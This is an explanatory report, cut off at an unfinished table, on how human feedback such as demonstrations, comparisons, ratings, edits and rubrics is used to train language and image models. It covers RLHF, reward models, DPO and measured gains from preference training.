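# Human feedback in the training of language and image models, and its share of recent AI progress

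## What goes into a modern AI model, and where does human feedback enter?

Human feedback is information that people produce to show a model what it should do, such as an example answer, a vote for one of two pictures, a score, a correction or a list of grading criteria. Developers use it on generative models, which write text or draw images, after those models have learned from an enormous collection of existing text or images. Nearly all the chatbots and image generators in wide use today were trained with some form of it. They have also benefited from faster chips, better algorithms and cleaner data over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the recent progress in AI is due to feedback. People also use the term "human feedback" to mean different things.

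This section uses two models as examples, mostly because their developers have published unusually detailed accounts of how they were built. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a language model from the chip company NVIDIA, and Qwen-Image-2.0 is an image model from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba.

### A language model, from web pages to release

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion, but uses only 55 billion to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word). Building a model starts with collecting text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a corpus in 19 categories. At first, roughly half of it was web material, either filtered for quality or synthetic (generated by another model). The rest included code, mathematics, academic and legal texts, and Wikipedia.

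Training then begins with pretraining, which is usually the longest stage. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next, which means lowering the average of −log p(next token | text so far). This requires no human grading, because the correct answer is already in the text. NVIDIA pretrained its model on 20 trillion tokens, choosing the first 15 trillion for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality. It had planned a longer run but cut it short after training became unstable twice. The engineers never found the cause of the second instability. NVIDIA also trained the model on a further 33 billion tokens to prepare it for inputs of up to a million tokens.

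The base model is the model after pretraining and before any further training. It can continue almost any text, but developers have not yet trained it specifically to be a good assistant. They test both base models and finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. For instance, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the score is the share that a model gets right.

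Post-training is everything after pretraining. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Other models wrote most of those examples. For ordinary conversation, NVIDIA took prompts from public collections of chats, used another company's model to draft several answers to each, and kept the answer a scoring model rated highest. It also worked with data vendors on research questions hard enough to need 50 to 100 web searches.

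The model then went through reinforcement learning. It attempted each task 16 times, a grader (often an automatic check, such as a known answer or a software test) scored the attempts, and training made the better ones more likely. NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialist models, for software engineering, office work, search and other fields, to teach the main model. The main model wrote an answer, and the relevant specialist scored it token by token. People's preferences entered most directly through the chat specialist, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a separate reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and the chat model is trained to score well on those predictions. Last, engineers stored the parameters at lower precision so that the model runs on less hardware, and NVIDIA released the base, finished and compressed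 versions.

The human data behind such a reward model can be fairly small. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that RLHF for a smaller related model, Nemotron 3 Nano, used part of a public set of about 140,000 user votes, human annotations from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (2025) project, and some synthetic safety data.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rough rule is six operations per active parameter per token. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its general supervised fine-tuning used at most about 70 billion tokens, roughly 0.35% of the number used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to generate every attempt before it can be scored.

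The stages overlap in practice. Many developers now add mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the former but more than the latter. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open language models from a university in Abu Dhabi, lists 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training for its largest model and 15.1 trillion of pretraining. Mid-training belongs with pretraining because the model is still learning to predict the next token. But the data already include instruction-following examples and transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. NVIDIA put text in the style of fine-tuning examples into pretraining itself. A 2026 base model has therefore already been trained on a good deal of material that once belonged to post-training, and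 comparing it with the finished model will miss whatever that material contributed.

The later stages can also repeat. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, and the second round of fine-tuning used the model's own best outputs. Some models skip preference training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that only the larger of the two NVIDIA models had an RLHF stage. The largest K2-Horizon model learned from verifiers that scored outcomes in five domains, then from demonstrations.

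### An image model, from captions to release

Image models go through much the same sequence. The Qwen team began with captioned pictures and ran them through eight filters to remove broken files, duplicates, pictures whose captions do not match, and so on (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). Pretraining mixes each image x₀ with random noise ε in some proportion t, giving xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. The network receives the noisy image and the caption, and learns to predict the difference ε − x₀ (Xu, Gao and colleagues, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, 2026). To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

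This took 700,000 training steps at low resolution, then another 250,000 at up to 2,048 pixels. Supervised fine-tuning took only about 10,000 steps, on images that people had helped to select for their looks. For the previous version of the model, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) required the selected images to be "clear, rich in detail, bright, and photorealistic", and a team with different tastes would have ended up with a different model. Other developers have AI models remove images with obvious defects before people review the rest, as in *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026).

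RLHF came next. Annotators scored images or chose between them, reward models learned to predict those judgments, and the team trained the image model to produce images that the reward models scored highly. The team also produced a faster version that generates an image in 4 steps instead of the full model's 40.

Feedback continues after release. The Qwen team collects user complaints and failed images and sorts them by apparent cause. If a failure seems to come from poor alignment with what people want, the system adjusts the rewards used in reinforcement learning. If the model seems never to have learned about what the user requested, the system gathers more training images, which people check before they are added to the pretraining data. An improvement that looks from outside like the result of better data may therefore have started with a user's complaint.

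### The inputs whose shares are in question

Both models needed four things. The first is hardware. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the fraction of that speed the engineers achieve, times the length of the run in seconds.

Algorithms are the design of the network and the methods for training it. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra is designed to use a tenth of its parameters at a time. Pretraining data is the text or images used in the first stage of training, including the work of choosing, filtering and, increasingly, generating them. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic. Human feedback is the remaining input.

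These ingredients are easier to separate on paper than in practice. NVIDIA pretrained its model largely in four-bit arithmetic, which requires both chips that support it and a method that keeps training stable. RLHF is even harder to classify, because it is an algorithm anyone can copy from a paper, but it does nothing without human judgments to learn from. Whether a gain from RLHF counts as algorithmic or human depends partly on the accounting convention.

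### What people actually supply

The feedback itself takes several forms.

- In a demonstration, a person writes the answer that the model should give. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how labelers did this for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.
- In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair of answers and gave the strength of their preference. The developers kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.
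- A rating is a score for one output on its own. Annotators for Qwen-Image-2.0 gave images one to five points for quality and again for fidelity, which covers things like physical consistency and telltale AI artifacts.
- For a correction, a person says what is wrong with an output or repairs it. In *HelpSteer3*, one group of annotators wrote comments on an answer and a separate group edited the answer to match.
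- A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading. For a question about a company's contracts, one criterion might be that the answer takes its total from the signed version and ignores the draft. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on automatically checked or rubric-graded tasks a standard stage of post-training, and uses five sets of tasks from the data vendor Surge AI.
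- A user vote comes from someone who is using a model. On public leaderboards, visitors choose between two anonymous outputs. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), each training example for the reward model is one vote between two images. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes feedback that users send through the thumbs buttons.

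Human feedback in the narrow sense means people's judgments and corrections of a model's outputs, in the form of comparisons, ratings, user votes and edits. The broad sense also includes the demonstrations, tasks, reference answers and rubrics that people write for training before the model has produced any output. The next section covers the mathematics of turning judgments and corrections into a training signal.

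Some cases are hard to classify. Picking attractive photographs for fine-tuning counts as human feedback only in the broad sense, as demonstrations do, because it doesn't involve judging a model's output. Ordinary web text doesn't count in either sense, because the people who wrote most of it weren't trying to train a model. If it did count, nearly everything a language model can do would come from human feedback, and it would be pointless to ask how much of AI progress is due to that feedback. Grades that a model gives are AI feedback, even if the model learned its standards from people.

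### Why human feedback drops out of most accounts

Most accounts of AI progress name two causes. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides the credit between more compute and more efficient algorithms. Epoch AI's earlier study of image classification, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, adds data as a third cause. Neither paper treats human feedback as a separate cause.

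The reason is how researchers measure progress. They choose a level of capability, usually a benchmark score, and compare the training compute needed to reach it in different years. They count any fall over time as software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as the work of "better algorithms or data", and acknowledges that the usual name, algorithmic progress, is probably a misnomer. Epoch AI's overview page, *AI software progress*, likewise includes algorithms, data quality and training techniques.

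Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons, and the resulting model matches an older one that took three times the compute. This factor of three is called a compute-equivalent gain. Because collecting the comparisons used hardly any compute, the annotators' work is counted in accounts of AI progress as a threefold improvement in algorithms. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took only about 65 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), compared with 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3 model. Neither figure includes the cost of collecting the labels.

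Estimates of AI progress can also leave out human feedback altogether. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress covers models from 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on pretraining, as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes. Epoch AI says that none of the pretraining estimates it gathered fully captures improvements in post-training, and that developers publish too little about post-training compute to work out a trend. Even for the progress researchers do measure, a precise breakdown "remains largely unknown", according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Human work could account for much or little of the unexplained progress.

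If a small model with post-training performs as well as a large one without it, it seems fair to treat human feedback as an efficiency gain and measure it by the compute saved. But some behaviour, such as declining to answer questions the model would probably get wrong, has no compute equivalent, because a base model would not show it reliably at any size.

How much credit human feedback deserves also depends on which capability is tested and how broadly the term is defined. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the problem that "level of performance" may mean something different on each benchmark. Human feedback makes this worse because some tests measure what the feedback targets. Comparisons and ratings are the natural place to look for why people like one chatbot's answers better than another's. The tasks and tests that people write for training may matter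 far more in explaining why models have become better at repairing software, but they count as human feedback only in the broad sense.

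## How do human preferences and corrections change a language model?

Today's preference training for chatbots grew out of work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train programs on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a formula for it, such as a backflip. Reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to score. So the team showed contractors pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A separate network learned to predict the contractors' choices and then scored the practice runs for them. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

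*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to text, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the whole range of requests customers sent to OpenAI's models. People preferred the answers of the smallest version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

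### The InstructGPT procedure

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers after a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model. The labelers wrote the rest because the team needed some instructions to start with, and people rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3.

In the first stage of training, the labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, going through the data 16 times. With further passes after the first, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people liked its answers more, so even at this stage accuracy at imitation was a poor guide to what people wanted.

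Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is quicker than judging pairs one at a time, since ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step.

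The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer. It takes in a prompt and a complete answer, and the new layer outputs one number instead of a probability for every token. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answered about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model's parameters in small steps to raise the scores. No labeler had to read these answers, so a limited number of judgments can guide a much larger amount of training. A team can also collect comparisons of the improved model's answers, fit a new reward model and train again. OpenAI did some of this, but most of InstructGPT's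 comparisons were of answers from models that had learned only from demonstrations.

### Turning votes into scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to people's choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

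Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the reward model scores a clear answer 1.5 and a rambling one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeler picks the clear answer is σ(1), or about 73%.

Training lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. If the labeler chose the clear answer, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeler chose the rambling one, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and the push on the two scores is almost three times as strong.

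Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match how often people choose each answer. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how widely people agree on which answer is better, not how much better it is. A typo that everyone notices can produce a large gap, while a serious factual error that half the labelers miss may produce none.

Only the difference between two scores matters, because adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. The formula predicts a nearly certain choice when the gap between scores is large, but real people make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95%. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues,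 reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose comparisons they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70%.

### From an Arena score to a win rate

Public leaderboards apply the same formula to whole models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes and counts only votes that people cast while the models are anonymous. It reports the results on a scale like the one for chess ratings. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark in which things that models have built compete head to head, gives the conversion for that scale:

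P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

This is the same curve in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 rating points. A lead of 10 rating points means an expected win rate of 51%, 50 points means 57%, 100 points 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. So users can prefer the lower-ranked model a third of the time even when the gap looks decisive on a leaderboard.

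Ties make win rates harder to interpret. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that the original Arena method counts a tie as half a win for each side. A 64% win rate could therefore mean 46 wins, 36 ties and 18 losses in 100 votes.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that then ran the leaderboard, presents ratings as a way to predict win rates between models. These predictions are less accurate when the two models are versions of the same one. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the log-odds of a win in such pairings were 1.37 times what the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. This is probably because two versions write nearly the same answer, so voters judge them on the few details that differ.

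Different sizes of the same model show a similar pattern. Leaving out ties, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct contests, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. In rating points, that is a lead of about 105 instead of 73. The effect is smaller when each tie counts as half a win, falling from 1.37 to 1.19 for versions of one model. It still matters for measuring human feedback, because the natural comparison is between a model before and after extra training. Subtracting one Arena score from the other will tend to understate how often people prefer the better version.

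### Raising the reward without drifting too far

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. If training pursued its score without limit, the language model could end up producing strange text that scores well and that nobody would like. RLHF therefore maximises the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the starting model, usually the one that has just learned from demonstrations. The average of the logarithm of π/π_ref is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant β sets how heavily the reward is reduced for moving away from the starting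 model. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points of reward.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model's output close to the text the reward model was trained on, and to discourage the model from collapsing into a single stock answer. InstructGPT's developers also rewarded the final version for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because preference training had lowered scores on some public language tests.

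This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives the clear and the rambling explanation of the blue sky equally often. Their rewards differ by 1, so with β at 0.5 the ideal trained model favours the clear one by e² to 1, or 88% to 12%. With β at 0.1 the odds become about 22,000 to 1, and the rambling answer practically disappears.

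The solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer with no chance under that model still has none afterwards. In this sense, preference training selects from what earlier training made possible. But with β at 0.1, two extra points of reward multiply an answer's odds by nearly 500 million, which could turn an answer too rare for anyone to have seen into the usual one. Real training falls short of this ideal because reinforcement learning can directly reward only the answers the model produces during training.

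### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the equation above to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so calculating it is impractical. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels out. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives

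−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l is the one the person rejected. The language model now acts as its own reward model, and its implied reward for an answer is how much more likely that answer has become since the start.

Before any training, both ratios equal 1, the predicted chance of the right choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference between the logarithms of the ratios becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.5, the predicted chance rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. Each pair is weighted by the predicted chance of the wrong choice, so this pair's weight falls from 50% to 33%. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could make the model's output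 degenerate.

DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, because the developer needs only a file of preference pairs and two copies of the model. But the pairs are fixed, so basic DPO learns only from answers that someone has already compared. In RLHF, the reward model scores fresh answers throughout training, including new kinds of mistakes. DPO's loss also depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer becomes less likely faster.

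### How much information a correction carries

In both methods, people judge whole answers, so their votes are less specific than corrections. If a labeler rejects a 300-word answer because of one false sentence, the vote doesn't show which sentence was false. It takes many votes on many answers to reveal that.

Information theory offers a rough way to compare them. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

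| Feedback | Information | Ways to train on it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote between two answers | At most 1 bit | Reward model, or DPO |
| Ranking of nine answers | At most 18.5 bits | Reward model, on 36 overlapping pairs |
| First wrong line of a 15-line solution, or "no error" | At most 4 bits | Reward model for single steps, or a prompt for the model to try again |
| Edit that adds 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 8 under the model | 60 bits | Imitation, DPO or a penalty for needing edits |
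| Written comment | Depends on the comment | Rewriting followed by DPO, or a signal for each token |

Votes carry less information than the limits allow. If all the disagreement among InstructGPT's labelers were random error, each labeler would pick the better answer about 84% of the time, and a vote would carry little more than a third of a bit. An edit carries far more because the person supplies new text, but the figure of 60 bits only measures how unlikely that text was under the model. It would be just as high if the text were wrong or contained information the model could not have had.

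### Learning from edits

Hired annotators edited the answers in HelpSteer3, but people who use AI to draft emails or code also edit its output because they need the result. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) explains how to learn from a prompt x, a draft y and an edited version y′. A developer can train the model to imitate the edit by maximising log π(y′ | x), or use DPO with y′ as the chosen answer and y as the rejected one. The developer can also count the changes, train a model to predict that count, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model write drafts that need fewer changes.

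Which training method works best depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. If they fix everything, the edited text is worth imitating. But someone in a hurry may fix only the worst sentence, and a model trained to imitate the result also learns the remaining faults. A preference pair of the draft and the edited version is still useful in that case, because the edited version is better even if neither is good.

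The team tested this with a language model that played the user and edited drafts to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting. The thorough user applied every preference and the partial user only some. In every test, a thorough user then edited new drafts, and the table gives the amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
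|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As expected, imitation improved summaries little when the edits were partial. DPO made summaries worse when the edits were thorough, even though those edits contained more information. Adding the two losses worked far better on summaries but did not reliably do so on emails. Misra and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning option, which they considered hard to implement. Real users are also less consistent than a model with a list of preferences.

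A more serious difficulty is that people have information the model doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical notes that software had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one change with no support in the model's input. The clinician may have seen a lab result or talked to a colleague. A model trained to imitate such edits learns to write down information it was never given, such as lab results.

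Real edits of this kind are private, so the team built a partly artificial set for its training experiments, using GPT-5.5 to work details from real clinicians' hospital summaries into drafts by three small models. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the team removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, the original model's summary was better supported than that of the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on the filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

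### Learning from comments and conversations

Many users reply that an answer is too long or that the code doesn't run, rather than editing it themselves. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were new attempts at the same request with some kind of feedback, and only 1% were praise. To train on a comment, the researchers had a model rewrite its answer to address the comment, then used DPO with the rewrite as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

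OpenAI's o3 model judged the trained model's answers against ChatGPT's original ones on held-out WildChat conversations. The win rate rose from 32.5% before training to 52.0% after. Much of this gain didn't depend on the users' comments, since a model trained on new answers to the same requests, written without seeing the comments, reached 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of answers to single requests, the comments added only half a percentage point. The comments seem to help mostly with what particular users want.

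Filtering mattered more, since most of the gain disappeared when the researchers did not use reward models to discard bad rewrites and poor prompts. User comments are plentiful, but in this study they helped little without another model to sort them.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip both the rewrite and the reward model. They take the original answer and calculate the probability of each token twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for token i is

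A_i = log[π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)],

where o is the user's message. In their example, a user wants a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. With the complaint in the prompt, the model gives the surplus words a lower probability. If a word falls from 50% to 5%, its signal is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in that position. One short complaint thus becomes a separate correction for every token, with no person marking any of them.

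The method only works if the model can already interpret the complaint, and the gains so far are mostly modest. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following explicit instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 on difficult maths and coding prompts. The users in these conversations were complaining about answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so feedback on the Qwen models' own answers might work better.

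### Correcting a single step

In a long calculation, one mistake can make every later line wrong. A wrong final answer shows that there is a mistake but not where it is, and training that penalises the whole solution also penalises the correct lines.

Some developers therefore pay people to find the mistake. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the essayist circe describes how a friend did this for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The friend wrote a maths problem with a single definite answer, and a model that had been given the answer tried to work out the reasoning behind it. If the reasoning went wrong, the friend marked the first bad line and wrote a correct one, and the model continued from there. Reaching a sound solution typically took up to three or four corrections. Other mathematicians checked each problem, and the friend earned nothing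 for problems that the model solved quickly.

A developer can use the corrected line in such a record as a demonstration of what to write after the lines before it. The bad line and its replacement also form a preference pair in which both follow the same earlier lines, so DPO can compare two single steps instead of two complete solutions. The developer can also use the marks to train a reward model that scores each step. A vote between two complete solutions would isolate a mistake this precisely only if the solutions differed in a single line.

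Pointing out where a mistake is may be useful even without correcting it. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people had judged each step of model-written maths solutions. They turned the judgments into simulated user comments, such as a remark that step 3 seemed to contain an error, and had a model rewrite the solutions. After DPO on the rewrites, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The gains extended to science questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. But the researchers compared the trained model only with the model before this training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on maths problems in general, as happened with the rewrites that ignored users' comments.

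The work that circe describes also combines both senses of human feedback. Marking and replacing a bad line is feedback in the narrow sense, while writing the problem and its answer is feedback only in the broad sense. The problem and answer may be more useful in the long run, because a developer can keep reusing them with an automatic check.

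## What does preference training improve in language models, and by how much?

The most direct way to measure what feedback adds is to test the same model before and after training on it. The results vary widely with the test. People may prefer the trained model's answers more than 80% of the time even though its exam scores hardly change.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from GPT-3 85% of the time. The prompts came from customers whose requests were not used in training. InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples to help it follow instructions. On the Arena scale, adding those examples cut InstructGPT's lead roughly in half, from about 300 rating points to about 155, without any further training.

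Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a version of the same size trained only on demonstrations. This is the cleanest measure of the preference stage, because both models had already learned from people's example answers. But InstructGPT's lead over the demonstration-trained model was, if anything, slightly larger than its lead over the prompted GPT-3, even though the demonstration-trained model ranked above the prompted GPT-3. Given this inconsistency and margins of error of a few points, the win rates can't show exactly how much each stage contributed.

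InstructGPT's answers also improved in ways that are easier to check. On tasks that should be answered using only the supplied text, such as summaries, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. On two tests of social bias, it was no better than GPT-3.

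Part of the gain came from training on requests like those customers send. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The collections favor tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification. About 18% of customers' requests were for classification or question answering, while 57% were for brainstorming or open-ended writing.

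Training InstructGPT on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore argued that more work of this kind was a better investment than a larger model, at least for the requests their customers sent.

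Reinforcement learning on its own lowered the model's test scores in reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Mixing in pretraining text lifted sentence completion above GPT-3's level, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on the other two. Raising the KL penalty worked less well, since it reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored reading comprehension. The effect also seems to depend on model size, as Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF tended to raise standard test scores for large models and lower them for small ones.

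### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI later gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The prompts included worked answers to similar questions, which showed the base model what kind of reply was expected.

Individual scores changed much more than the average, rising on 13 exams and falling on 15. Chemistry rose from 58% to 72%, while microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%. But the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so that drop was only four answers, and much of the variation across exams is probably chance.

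OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability". This is a fair reading of its comparison, which used multiple-choice questions with examples in the prompt and tested preference training as it was done in 2023. OpenAI left out essays and other free-response questions because the trained model would probably have had an advantage from its ability to follow instructions, which is a large part of what preference training offers users.

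### Does post-training only teach style?

*LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, generalized this pattern, proposing that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference training. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

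Other early results fit this view. Türkoğlu describes an experiment in which training on 9,000 conversations produced better chatbots than training on 450,000 examples from a public instruction collection. In another, training on selected conversations raised scores on a chat test but barely changed MMLU scores.

But most of this evidence comes from chat, where style matters a lot. The claim is harder to defend for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without any demonstrations first. Its accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Writing out long chains of reasoning could count as a format, but that definition would include much of what people mean by being good at mathematics.

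A defender of the claim could still reply that the base model already had the ability and the training only brought it out. Testing this requires more than one model and more than one kind of task.

### How close base models are to their limit

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that a developer can expect to reach after post-training, given the compute spent on pretraining. They gathered results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve,

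q(C) = y₀ + L · σ(a + b log₁₀ C),

where C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest possible value, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The curve is meant to lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute, so the fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Zhang and colleagues avoided using the single best model because one freak result could set the limit. For example, one version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%.

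At 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the estimated limits are as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score within reach after post-training |
|---|---|---|
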